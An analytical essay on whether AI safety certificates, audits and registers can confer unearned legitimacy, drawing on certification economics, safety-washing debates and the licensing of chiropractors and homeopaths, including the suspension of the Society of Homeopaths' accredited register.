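# Can safety certification give AI systems legitimacy they have not earned?

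## What certificates, licences, audits and registers claim

In safety certification, someone other than the maker checks a product, service, person or organisation against a written standard and publicly states that it passed. Electrical goods, aircraft parts, laboratories and organic vegetables all carry marks from such checks. Governments and companies are now building similar systems for artificial intelligence, with outside audits of the firms that develop the largest models, certificates for how a business manages its AI, and official lists of auditors. Certification marks are useful because almost nobody can check for themselves. But a buyer or judge may take a mark to cover more than anyone checked, and an AI system may then gain a standing that its evidence does not support.

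The size of that risk depends partly on what each kind of mark means, and the terms are used inconsistently. The US National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives its own definitions because the terms vary so much between states that comparison is difficult. Usage is even less consistent in AI. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and assurance interchangeably, and that the ambiguity "continues to fuel misaligned expectations". This section therefore starts by defining five terms.

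### Five words

A licence, such as a driving licence, is legal permission to practise or sell, without which the activity is forbidden. A certificate is a statement by a body other than the maker that something met a stated standard. A factory gets an ISO 9001 certificate, for example, when an outside firm examines how it manages quality and finds that it meets that standard. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction, because the law requires a worker to hold a licence but not a certification. The distinction is less clear when a government forbids the sale of a product until it is certified. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

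Accreditation is approval of the body that certifies or audits, not of the things that body examines. Similarly, an agency accredits a university but leaves it to examine the students.

A register is an official list of people, firms or products. Getting onto one may take little more than a form and a fee, as with many national registers of companies. Some medicines registers list homeopathic remedies without requiring proof that they work. A register can also be a licence in all but name. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from 2029, people who are not on the state's planned register of AI auditors will be barred from carrying out certain audits.

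An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a report, like the yearly audit of a company's accounts. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this work from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adds that the auditor must have the criteria before starting. A certifier issues a certificate only after a firm passes, but an audit report can record a failure. A company that says it "has undergone an independent audit" may therefore have failed it.

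The terms "certificate", "licence", "audit" and "register" do not indicate how much checking was done. The State of Oklahoma gives its lawmakers a list of types of regulation, ranked by how much they restrict people who want to trade. Private certification is near the bottom, registration is higher, government certification is above that, and the occupational licence is at the top. A demanding private certifier may examine an applicant much more closely than a state does for registration, although registration ranks higher.

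"External" is also ambiguous. ISO/IEC classifies checks by who controls them. A firm that vouches for itself issues a declaration. Certification requires a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A consultant whom the firm hires and controls still counts as the firm checking itself. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and looks at who decides which systems the assessor may see, what questions they may ask, and how much of the findings becomes public.

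### From a question to a conclusion

Take an invented case. A company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and it wants a certificate.

1. The certifier chooses a question: does the chatbot ever recommend more than the maximum dose on the label? The standard allows unsafe answers to at most 2% of such questions.
2. The certifier applies a method, putting 300 questions, all in English, to the version on sale in March.
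3. The result is no unsafe answers. If the true rate were above about 1%, a clean run of 300 would turn up less than one time in twenty, so the chatbot passes.
4. The certifier issues a mark, along with a document that gives its scope, meaning what the check covered and so what it left out.
5. A hospital manager sees the mark, concludes that the chatbot is safe for patients, and installs it in September.

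ISO/IEC names the middle steps of this sequence. Testing determines a characteristic of the object, review considers whether the testing was adequate, decision is the conclusion that the object has or has not met the requirements, and attestation is the issuing of the statement. The standard cautions that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, but few certificate holders reprint this caution. It also provides for surveillance, which means repeating the checks to keep the statement valid, and for suspending or withdrawing the statement when the object stops meeting the requirements.

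The certifier does not control what the manager concludes from the certificate. The test used 300 English questions about single doses, but the hospital's patients may ask in Spanish or about two drugs taken together, and the company may have replaced the model by September. Nobody has lied, but the manager now holds a belief that the test cannot support.

### The assurance gap

The assurance gap is the difference between what readers infer from a mark and what the method behind it supports. It can arise in three ways.

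A certification test may not measure the property people care about, which is a failure of validity. The chatbot's certifier measured overdoses, while the hospital cared about harm to patients, which includes bad advice on drug interactions. Certificates are prone to this failure because passing requires a defined threshold. Bogen places assessments on a range from broad exploration, which can reveal harms nobody had thought of, to the measurement of one harm against a defined benchmark, which is best at triggering action. Certificates fall near the narrow end almost by definition. Even a narrow benchmark may not measure what its name suggests, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress on safety at all.

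AlgoSoc's opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) argues that certifying or licensing large general-purpose models can never resolve their dangers, because these typically emerge in use, through contact with people and other systems. This is a good argument against treating a model's certificate as valid for every hospital that installs it. It is weaker against a certificate for one use in one setting, where a tester can also examine the people and surrounding systems.

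A certifier may also test for the right thing but test it weakly. Suppose the certifier had put 20 questions to the chatbot instead of 300, again with no unsafe answers. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice 13% of the time would still get that result about one time in sixteen, and the certificate could look the same as one based on 300 questions. A test can also be weak because the assessor sees only what the maker chooses to show, or because the pass mark is set after the results are in. Bogen therefore asks evaluators to define the worrying threshold before they test, and to disclose their methods and the version of the system they examined.

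A certificate can also mislead because somebody misreports the test results. AlgoSoc's example is the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products carried salmonella in 2008 despite a certification system. When tests came back positive, the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest until they got a negative, and the company reused old negative results to cover new positive ones. If each sample from a contaminated batch has an 80% chance of testing positive, a company that tests ten samples has about an 89% chance of getting at least one negative. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. AlgoSoc offers the case as a warning about certifying AI, and it is a fair warning about who holds the test results, though not about the quality of the test. Salmonella was the right thing to test for, and a better test would not have helped because the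 company was hiding the results.

Much milder misreporting can have some of the same effect, as when an advertisement shortens "met the dosing standard in March" to "certified safe".

Readers can also trust a mark less than its method deserves. According to one reply to *Beware safety washing* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, existing standards weakened and feeble certification schemes multiplied when large companies joined the Fair Trade movement. A shopper who sees similar labels, some of them meaningless, has reason to discount them all. A firm that paid for a rigorous check then gets little benefit from it and may buy a cheaper one the next year.

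### Earned and unearned legitimacy

A mistaken belief matters most when someone acts on it, so legitimacy here means acceptance by people whose acceptance has consequences. Customers buy the product, a court may treat a certificate as a sign that the maker took reasonable care, an insurer may agree to cover the risk, and lawmakers may accept a certificate in place of proof that a firm has complied with a statute.

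Acceptance is earned only to the extent that it would survive if all these people read the full report, understood the method and knew what it left out. In the chatbot case, a hospital would be giving the product roughly the acceptance it had earned if it used it only for English questions about single doses and asked for a new test after each update.

Under this distinction, whether legitimacy is earned depends on the method of assessment, so luck can make the outcome a poor guide to it. A safe product has unearned legitimacy if its certificate involved no real checking, while a product that failed in a way no competent tester could have foreseen may have earned all of its legitimacy. A mark can also confer legal standing without misleading anyone. If a statute grants a benefit to every firm on a register, a firm receives it even when the judge, the regulator and the firm itself all know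 that registration involves no checking. Only a change in the law would fix this, because everyone involved is already well informed.

### Safety-washing and its neighbours

Safety-washing is using safety work, or the appearance of it, to seem safer than the evidence shows. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, modelled on "greenwashing", in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl traced this claim to a single book, apparently hostile to Chevron, and allowed that it might mislead. The post's AI example is a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl argued that as AI alignment attracts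 money and attention, more people will have a reason to present their work as safer than it is. The word is probably older than the post, since one reader remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Washing can happen without any intent to deceive. Scholl's other example was the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that such signs help the environment a little and that people who earnestly care put up some of them, though hotels might care less if water were cheaper. A safety team can likewise be sincere while its employer overstates the team's work in advertising.

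Plain fraud does need intent. Parnell's company knew about the positive tests and hid them, and prosecutors could prove it. Washing can be made up entirely of true statements, which makes it harder to punish and probably much more common.

Ethics-washing is an older charge than safety-washing, and it concerns a company's values more than the hazards of its product. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, connects it with self-regulation and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior". Companies usually practise it through principles, advisory boards and in-house offices. According to *How can we know if you are serious* (2025), a paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, several technology firms set up offices of ethics and responsibility, publicised them as proof of good conduct and then closed them. Certificates are mostly a matter of safety-washing, because a claim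 to be safe can in principle fail a test, while a claim to be ethical is hard to disprove.

Audit-washing happens when an audit reassures people more than its criteria, the auditor's access or the auditor's independence justify. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They think external audits are better only if the standards are credible, and they do not trust the industry to write those standards.

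A commenter on *Beware safety washing* objected to the term because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter predicted that the charge will end up being used to attack people with a different view of the problem. The post's author agreed that this was a danger but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the commenter implied. The objection is strongest when "washing" means working on the wrong kind of safety. It is weaker against the definition used here, which compares what a company conveys with what its own evidence shows. Two people who disagree about which AI risks matter can still agree that 300 questions about doses do not establish that a chatbot is safe for patients.

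Bietti warns of an opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which people disgusted by ethics washing dismiss ethics as well. People could dismiss AI audits in the same way, including good ones.

### What would answer the question

The question is pressing because six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though their voluntary pledges set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Illinois and California have also passed audit laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Customers, courts and insurers may therefore soon see many of these marks.

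The worry that certification gives AI systems unearned legitimacy would be justified if people who see a mark accept a product more readily than people who read the report behind it, and if products with marks are no safer than those without. Experiments can test the first condition. To test the second, researchers can compare the later safety records of certified and uncertified firms, which is feasible for hospitals or factories but hardly yet for AI, where marks are too new. The closest substitute is to study occupations that won licences while people still disputed whether their methods worked, and check whether better evidence followed the licence or the licence replaced that evidence. The worry would be weaker if people interpreted marks cautiously, if marks went mostly to safer products, and if acceptance fell when a certifier withdrew a mark.

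## Theory of how much a certificate should persuade

A certificate should raise a reader's confidence that a product is safe only if safe products are more likely to get one than unsafe products are. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the reader's confidence should rise.

### Two pass rates

Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 700 are safe. It passes 95% of the safe ones, which makes 665, and 80% of the unsafe ones, which makes 240. Of the 905 certified systems, 665 are safe, or 73.5%. A buyer who picked at random from all 1,000 would have a 70% chance of getting a safe one, so the certificate raises that chance by 3.5 percentage points.

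A buyer who believes that the certifier passes only 10% of unsafe systems expects 30 unsafe systems among 695 certificates, and so puts the chance that a certified system is safe at 95.7%. The extra 22 points are the assurance gap, which comes entirely from the buyer's mistaken belief about how many unsafe systems pass.

A certificate should multiply the odds of safety by the pass rate of safe systems divided by that of unsafe ones. The odds here start at 7 to 3, and the true ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, but the trusting buyer used 95/10. Strictness alone therefore does not make a certificate evidence of safety. If a certifier rejects half of all applicants, safe and unsafe alike, the ratio is 1 and its certificate should not change anyone's estimate. The same is true of a check unrelated to safety, such as whether the paperwork is complete. In both cases the probability of safety should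 stay at 70%, but the trusting buyer still arrives at 96%.

The gap also depends on what share of systems are safe to begin with. If 95% are, the informed buyer estimates a 95.8% chance that a certified system is safe and the trusting buyer estimates 99.4%, a difference that hardly matters. If only 30% are, the informed buyer's estimate is 34% and the trusting buyer's is 80%.

In this example, a refusal is more informative than a certificate. The certifier turns away 35 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones, so a refused system has only a 37% chance of being safe. Readers often never learn of refusals, though. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that certifiers may keep them quiet because sellers want to avoid the stigma and because secrecy can add to a certifier's market power. If the certifier published its pass rate, the trusting buyer, who expected 695 passes, would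 be surprised to find 905. But a buyer determined to trust the certifier could explain the 905 by supposing that about 95% of the systems were safe.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

Buyers want certificates because sellers know things that buyers do not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how this can destroy a market. He assumes that a car's quality, measured by what it is worth to its owner, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The cars on sale then have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so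 nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the remedies, but does not model how a certifier would behave. He says only, in a remark about schools, that the certifying establishment "must be credible".

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a single profit-seeking certifier that can discover a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, by Quesada and Peyrache, extends the model and spells out two more assumptions, that the seller has no other way to signal quality and that buyers can rely on the certifier to follow its announced rule. Lizzeri finds that in a class of such markets the certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum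 standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains.

A simple market in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) shows why a certifier can earn more by telling buyers less. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect, so without a certifier everything sells for 0.5. A certifier that reported exact quality would earn the most by charging 0.25. Only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would collect 0.125 per product on the market. Suppose instead that the certifier gives the same mark to everyone who pays, and that buyers treat any product without it as worthless. A product then sells for 0.5 with the mark and for nothing without it, so every seller will pay a fee of just under 0.5. The certifier collects nearly four times as much, buyers learn nothing, and sellers hand over almost all their income.

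In Lizzeri's model, buyers know the mark is uninformative and pay only for average quality, so there is no assurance gap. The model explains how such a mark can become one that no seller will risk going without, but not why anyone would believe it. Readers would believe it only if they were also wrong about the pass rates.

The result also depends on quality being fixed before the certifier arrives. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers choose how much to invest in quality, they have no reason to invest unless the certifier reveals something. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier then raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers could see it for themselves. This version fits AI better, since developers choose how much to spend on safety.

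Unlike Akerlof's car owners, developers are also often unsure how safe their own systems are. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) study the seller of a product of unknown quality. They find that a profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, so the market gets only partial disclosure. A buyer who sees no certificate then cannot tell whether the product's maker got a bad result or no result.

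### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition lets sellers choose who judges them, which Lerner and Tirole (2006) study in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, a seller picks a certifier, the certifier gives an opinion and may demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt the product. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the seller, and users take this into account. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more people.

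Suppose buyers will adopt a system only if they think it at least 90% likely to be safe. If they start at 70%, a certificate will persuade them only if the certifier passes no more than about 25% of unsafe systems. If they start at 88%, the seller can use a certifier that passes 77% of unsafe systems. Sellers want the most lenient certifier that will still persuade buyers, so well-regarded products end up with lenient certifiers. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, reports the same pattern in technical standards: better standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to their sponsors. A lenient certifier is therefore not in itself evidence of a bad product. Lerner and Tirole conclude that partial regulation of attractive products can do harm.

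All of this requires users to know which certifiers are soft. If they assume that every certifier passes only 10% of unsafe systems, a seller loses nothing by going to the softest one, and a rigorous certifier has trouble finding clients. AI auditing is a young market full of unfamiliar names, so it is probably closer to this case than to the model.

Even a certifier with no competitors may have reason to be only moderately accurate. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, assume that good products always pass, that the certifier catches bad ones with some probability, and that everyone pays the same upfront fee. Good sellers want an accurate certifier. Bad sellers also want the certificate to be somewhat persuasive, but they apply only if they have a fair chance of passing. The certifier needs both groups as customers, so its profit is highest at middling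 accuracy, and a certifier with too strong a reputation for accuracy has reason to become less careful. A second certifier improves accuracy if each seller can hold only one certificate, but reduces it if sellers can hold several, because the certifiers then share the same customers and each has reason to be less precise.

### Acceptance without belief

The buyers in these models always ask how likely a product is to be good, but many people who accept certificates may not. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Their examples include the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and the econometric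 analysis that reassures investors although perhaps nobody has read it.

Rules adopted for this reason often fit the actual work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan say that organisations therefore separate their formal rules from their daily work, which they call decoupling. The formal structure stays in place, staff get on with the job informally, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Outsiders cooperate, and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value. The argument is strongest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan observe that a customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. The safety of a general-purpose AI system is also hard to judge.

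Meyer and Rowan do not conclude that any of this is fraud. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and they think mutual good faith may be the best way to get people to try hard. Their essay does not report results. It proposes hypotheses and suggests tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

If they are right, better information would not always close the assurance gap. The trusting buyer in the Bayes example would act differently after learning the true pass rate, but a hospital manager who needs to show that the hospital followed procedure would find the certificate just as useful.

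Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing in Britain and North America has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts into medicine, teaching and the environment, and traces this to political demands for accountability. If that is the cause, the number of audits is poor evidence that audits work, because a politician can answer such a demand by ordering one. But *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), which sets out how auditing creates the conditions for its own expansion, concludes that auditing can add value as well as destroy it.

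Organisations' own structures, such as grievance procedures, can also shape what judges count as obeying the law, a process that *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls legal endogeneity. In its random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly deferred to these structures over time. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge cannot observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of these structures.

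The two papers use the same data set, so they do not independently confirm each other. Some of the employers' advantage may also be deserved, if firms with grievance procedures discriminate less. Still, this is the nearest thing in the theoretical literature to unearned legitimacy with legal consequences, and judges cannot observe the safety of an AI system either.

### Reputation as a safeguard

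The main counterargument is that certifiers have nothing to sell except trust. Bouvard and Levy quote Thomas McGuire, a former executive of the credit rating agency Moody's, who called the agency's track record "our bread and butter".

Strausz works out when this is enough to keep a certifier honest. A new seller arrives in each period, and the certifier can either examine the product for a fee or take a bribe and announce top quality without examining it. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and once they catch a false report they never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if its future honest income is worth more than the largest bribe. Suppose the fee is 0.25 as before, inspection costs nothing and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe. The worst sellers would then pay up to 0.75 for a top rating, while honest work earns 0.125 in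 an average period, so the certifier has to value its future honest income at six periods' average earnings or more.

Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false report. If they caught only one in ten, the six periods would become sixty. Buyers quickly find out when a toaster is faulty, but an AI system may fail rarely, or in ways that nobody traces back to it, in which case reputation protects buyers much less.

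According to Strausz, honesty also requires high fees and plenty of future business, so it is easier to sustain when one certifier serves the whole market. Lizzeri, however, finds that competition can bring full disclosure. A market with many certifiers may therefore have better disclosure rules but give certifiers less reason to follow them.

Economists have argued about this most in the case of credit ratings. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, contrary to the common view that agencies went wrong when the firms they rate began to pay them. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation works only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation is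 certain to inflate its ratings. They support this by showing that the three main agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing proportion of subprime mortgage securities over eight years. An AI certifier that depends on fees from a few large developers would be in the same position, with less reputation to lose.

The effect of who pays for certification is less clear than critics of certification markets often suppose. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that certification is more informative when sellers buy it than when buyers do. Buyers pay for an inspection only when they are unsure of a product's quality, so a certifier that depends on them sets its price to keep them unsure.

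A scheme may also improve with age. Firms that have already passed benefit from stricter standards that keep weaker rivals out, and certifiers learn from failures. If the certifier in the Bayes example cut its pass rate for unsafe systems from 80% to 10% over a few years, the buyer's trust would eventually be justified. On this view, it is reasonable to accept a weak certificate today to get a strong one later. Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests the opposite, because an organisation that has secured its acceptance has a strong incentive to keep inspection light.

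### What evidence could decide

Theory cannot supply the numbers the Bayes example needs: what share of systems are safe, how often safe and unsafe ones pass, and what readers believe about those rates. The pass rates are especially hard to measure, because measuring them requires a way to identify unsafe systems without relying on the certifier. Theory alone also cannot show whether more certifiers would help, because the answer depends on assumptions about what buyers know and how many certificates a seller can hold.

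The theories differ over things researchers can observe, such as the safety records of certified and uncertified products. Equal records would suggest a ratio near 1. Worse records for certified products would suggest that weak firms seek the mark most eagerly, a possibility one study examined with trust seals on websites.

Researchers can also change who chooses and pays the certifier, as an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, did. If reputation already keeps certifiers honest, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund should barely change their reports. If sellers have been choosing lenient certifiers, reported failures should rise.

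Telling buyers the true pass rates would show whether they accept a certification mark out of mistaken belief or as ceremony. If they accept it because they overrate the test, their confidence and purchases should both fall. If they accept it because the procedure calls for one, they will report less confidence but keep buying.

The remaining test is how certification changes over time. If reputation disciplines certifiers, one caught in a false report should lose most of its clients, and a scheme should refuse more applicants of the same quality and withdraw more marks as it ages. If Meyer and Rowan's account is right, inspections should instead get lighter as the mark becomes customary, and a scandal should lead to a new procedure while most clients stay.

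## The record of licensing chiropractors and homeopaths

Chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, won legal recognition in the United States and Britain while doctors still disputed many of their claims. So did naturopaths, who combine diet, herbs and other "natural" treatments, in parts of the United States. Homeopaths use remedies so diluted that often none of the original substance remains. They need no licence in Britain, but from 2014 to 2021 their largest professional body held an official quality mark. In each case officials checked the practitioners and, at least at first, left the treatment alone. (The remedies go through separate product registers.)

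### What a licensing board checks

Every US state makes it a crime to practise medicine without a licence, and defines medicine with broad words such as diagnosis, treatment and cure. A chiropractor not covered by a licensing law therefore risks prosecution, and courts have upheld such prosecutions of several kinds of alternative practitioner. The US Supreme Court approved medical licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), saying that states may protect people from ignorance and incapacity as well as from deception and fraud. An examination in anatomy and hygiene guards against ignorance, but it does little to stop patients being deceived when a whole occupation sincerely believes in a treatment that does not work.

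The US Department of Education authorises the Council on Chiropractic Education to accredit chiropractic colleges, according to BrainLine's *Selecting complementary health practitioner*. The colleges train students, and the states license graduates. None of these bodies is responsible for finding out whether the treatment works. A state could license water diviners in the same way, checking that each one had a diploma, insurance and no convictions, without ever learning whether divining finds water.

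A licence can also permit much more than the training covers. Colorado's law defines naturopathic medicine as a system for preventing, diagnosing and treating "injuries, diseases and conditions of the human body". Science-Based Medicine's *Six reasons CAM practitioners should not be licensed* objects that the schooling of complementary and alternative medicine (CAM) practitioners does not prepare them for so wide a scope. A physician's licence is just as broad, and would permit a dermatologist to operate on hearts. But hospitals, specialist boards and malpractice insurers limit what physicians do in practice, and a naturopath working alone in a private office faces fewer of those checks.

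### What followed: payment and permitted practice

A licence most directly affects who gets paid. In 1996 Washington State passed a law requiring insurers to pay for visits to every category of health care provider that the state licenses, including acupuncturists and naturopaths. Relias Media's *An Overview of Complementary and Alternative Medicine for the Primary Care Provider* reports that the insurers sued and lost in the state's supreme court. The state had checked that naturopaths were qualified, and the law required insurers to pay for naturopathy on that basis.

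Where insurers had a choice, they do not seem to have put much weight on evidence either. Relias Media reports that, in surveys of the industry, market forces drove the growth of coverage almost exclusively and proven efficacy counted for little. Insurers covered chiropractic because customers wanted it. The review *Chiropractic and CAM Utilization* describes a telephone survey in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut in which most insurers covered chiropractic, just under half covered acupuncture, and hardly any covered massage. All three states also license acupuncturists, so licensing alone cannot explain why fewer insurers covered acupuncture than chiropractic.

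Public insurers have been more selective. *Governing therapeutic pluralism*, a review of laws across the United States, counts 52 states and other jurisdictions that regulate acupuncturists, under laws dating from 1973 to 2017. Private insurers reimburse acupuncture in all of them, but Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does so in only six. Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, pays for acupuncture but does not let acupuncturists bill for it directly. Licensing laws in effect do the reverse, accepting the practitioner but not the treatment.

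State lawmakers have also been more cautious about requiring insurers to pay for particular treatments than about licensing the people who give them. *Health Insurance Mandates for Nonpharmacological Pain Treatments in 7 US States* found 13 proposals between January 2019 and August 2023 on insurance for pain treatments other than drugs. Chiropractic and acupuncture were the treatments named most consistently. Five states considered making coverage compulsory and none did, though California passed a law encouraging it. Four of the seven states included a requirement in their proposals that coverage be evidence-based, which is a test of the treatment that licensing boards do not apply.

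Licensed practitioners also seem to be allowed to do more. Dunn, Steel and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of global naturopathic education, regulation, and practice frameworks*, surveyed 65 naturopathic organisations in 29 countries. Organisations more often reported insurance rebates and full access to "controlled acts" (procedures legally reserved for authorised practitioners) where the law regulated naturopaths. Educational standards were also highest in those places. But only 29% of the organisations approached completed the survey, and the respondents were associations, schools and regulators with a stake in the profession. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what the rules allow, but poor evidence of whether patients do better.

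### Recognition at a price in Britain

British law recognised osteopaths in 1993 and chiropractors in 1994, and nobody may now practise either occupation without registering with its statutory council. Iyioha (2010), in *Law's Dilemma*, argues that such a statute makes a therapy an accepted healthcare option, but that osteopaths and chiropractors had to give up the esoteric foundations of their therapies to gain recognition. On this account, the state changed the occupations as well as endorsing them, by making them give up the claims that were hardest to defend.

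That is the best case for early recognition, and it resembles the argument in certification theory that a weak scheme can become strict later. An occupation that wants legal standing has a reason to drop its worst ideas, and a regulator can make sure it does. The American record fits this argument less well. Iyioha writes that getting a statute necessarily requires favourable evidence that the therapy works, yet Washington's insurance law required only a state licence. The amount of evidence required probably depends on who runs the process.

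Iyioha does not welcome the bargain. On this view, many alternative therapies consist of a long, personal encounter in which the practitioner adapts the treatment to the patient and the patient's beliefs contribute to the healing. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance and compares the results, filters out those elements as a "placebo effect". If the law accepts only that kind of evidence, therapies that depend on the encounter must either fail or become more like ordinary medicine, and patients who wanted the encounter lose it. Iyioha adds that, by some estimates, 30–40% of the services physicians recommend also lack good evidence.

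The point about physicians is fair, but it supports testing more of medicine rather than less of everything else. The argument about trials is weaker than it looks, because researchers can randomise patients to a complete homeopathic or chiropractic consultation and give a comparison group an equally long and attentive conversation without the remedy or manipulation. If both groups improve equally, the encounter helped but the remedy or manipulation did not. Patients may still be glad of the encounter, but a mark that certifies it should not lead anyone to rely on the treatment for a serious illness.

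### The Society of Homeopaths and its quality mark

In 2012 Parliament gave a public body, the Professional Standards Authority, the power to accredit voluntary registers of health workers whom the law does not otherwise regulate. A professional association keeps a register of its members, and the Authority examines how the association runs it. If it accredits the register, the members may display the Authority's Quality Mark. The Authority's *Consultation on the future shape of the Accredited Registers programme* lists the founding design principles, which included making no judgement about the effectiveness of any therapy and setting no education or training requirements for joining a register. The Authority thought it better to cover a broad range of the occupations that people were already using, and did not consider itself equipped to judge whether their therapies worked.

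Ministers knew that people might misread the mark. Parallel Parliament's *Professional Standards Authority Debate* (2013) records the government telling the House of Lords that accreditation does not imply that a therapy is effective, and that the scheme is not a form of regulation. But when the Authority accredited the Society of Homeopaths in September 2014, it announced that "patients and the public can have confidence" in the Society's register. A patient could easily take this statement about the register to be about homeopathy.

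The science writer Simon Singh told Rickman (2014), a journalist who covered the decision, that people on an accredited list should at least have insurance and a code of ethics, but that the mark also gave homeopathy credibility it did not deserve. The Society of Homeopaths soon used that credibility. In written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, it argued for homeopathy at the end of life and introduced itself as an organisation whose register the Authority had recently accredited. The statement was true, but whether dying patients should have homeopathy depends on whether it helps them, and the Authority had never intended the mark to show that.

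Trouble came from what individual homeopaths were telling the public. The Authority's *Society of Homeopaths* review describes several years of attempts to deal with it:

- In 2014 the Authority told the Society to make compliance with national advertising guidance a clearer requirement in its code of ethics.
- From 2016 it knew of concerns that some members offered CEASE, short for "Complete Elimination of Autistic Spectrum Expression".
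- In its 2017/18 decision it required the Society to make sure that members using CEASE followed the Society's own position on it.
- A year later it found that the Society let members advertise the acronym CEASE but not the full name, and recommended that the Society consider whether this was meaningful.
- In February 2020 it renewed the accreditation on condition that the Society forbid CEASE and advice on vaccination, and check all its members' websites.
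- In mid-2020 it learned that the Society's new head of professional standards and safeguarding had posted messages that seemed to oppose vaccination and to break the law on advertising cancer treatments.

A panel met in December 2020 and found that the Society did not fully meet six of the 11 standards. Members' websites still appeared to promote homeopathy for depression, autism, hyperthyroidism and arthritis. The Society had reviewed these websites and judged them compliant. The Authority suspended the accreditation for 12 months from 11 January 2021, and the Society's members had to stop using the mark. They could keep practising, because no law required them to be on a register.

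Formally, the Society lost the mark over complaints handling, recruitment and putting its members' interests ahead of the public's, not because homeopathy does not work. But nearly all the failures stemmed from claims about what homeopathy can treat, and nobody can decide whether such a claim is misleading without some view of the evidence. The Authority took its view from the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising and whose guidance says that homeopaths without medical qualifications should not refer to serious medical conditions. The Authority therefore formally kept its rule against judging therapies while relying on another body's judgement. A scheme that approves AI auditors on their procedures alone would face the same difficulty as soon as someone complained that an auditor's test did not measure safety.

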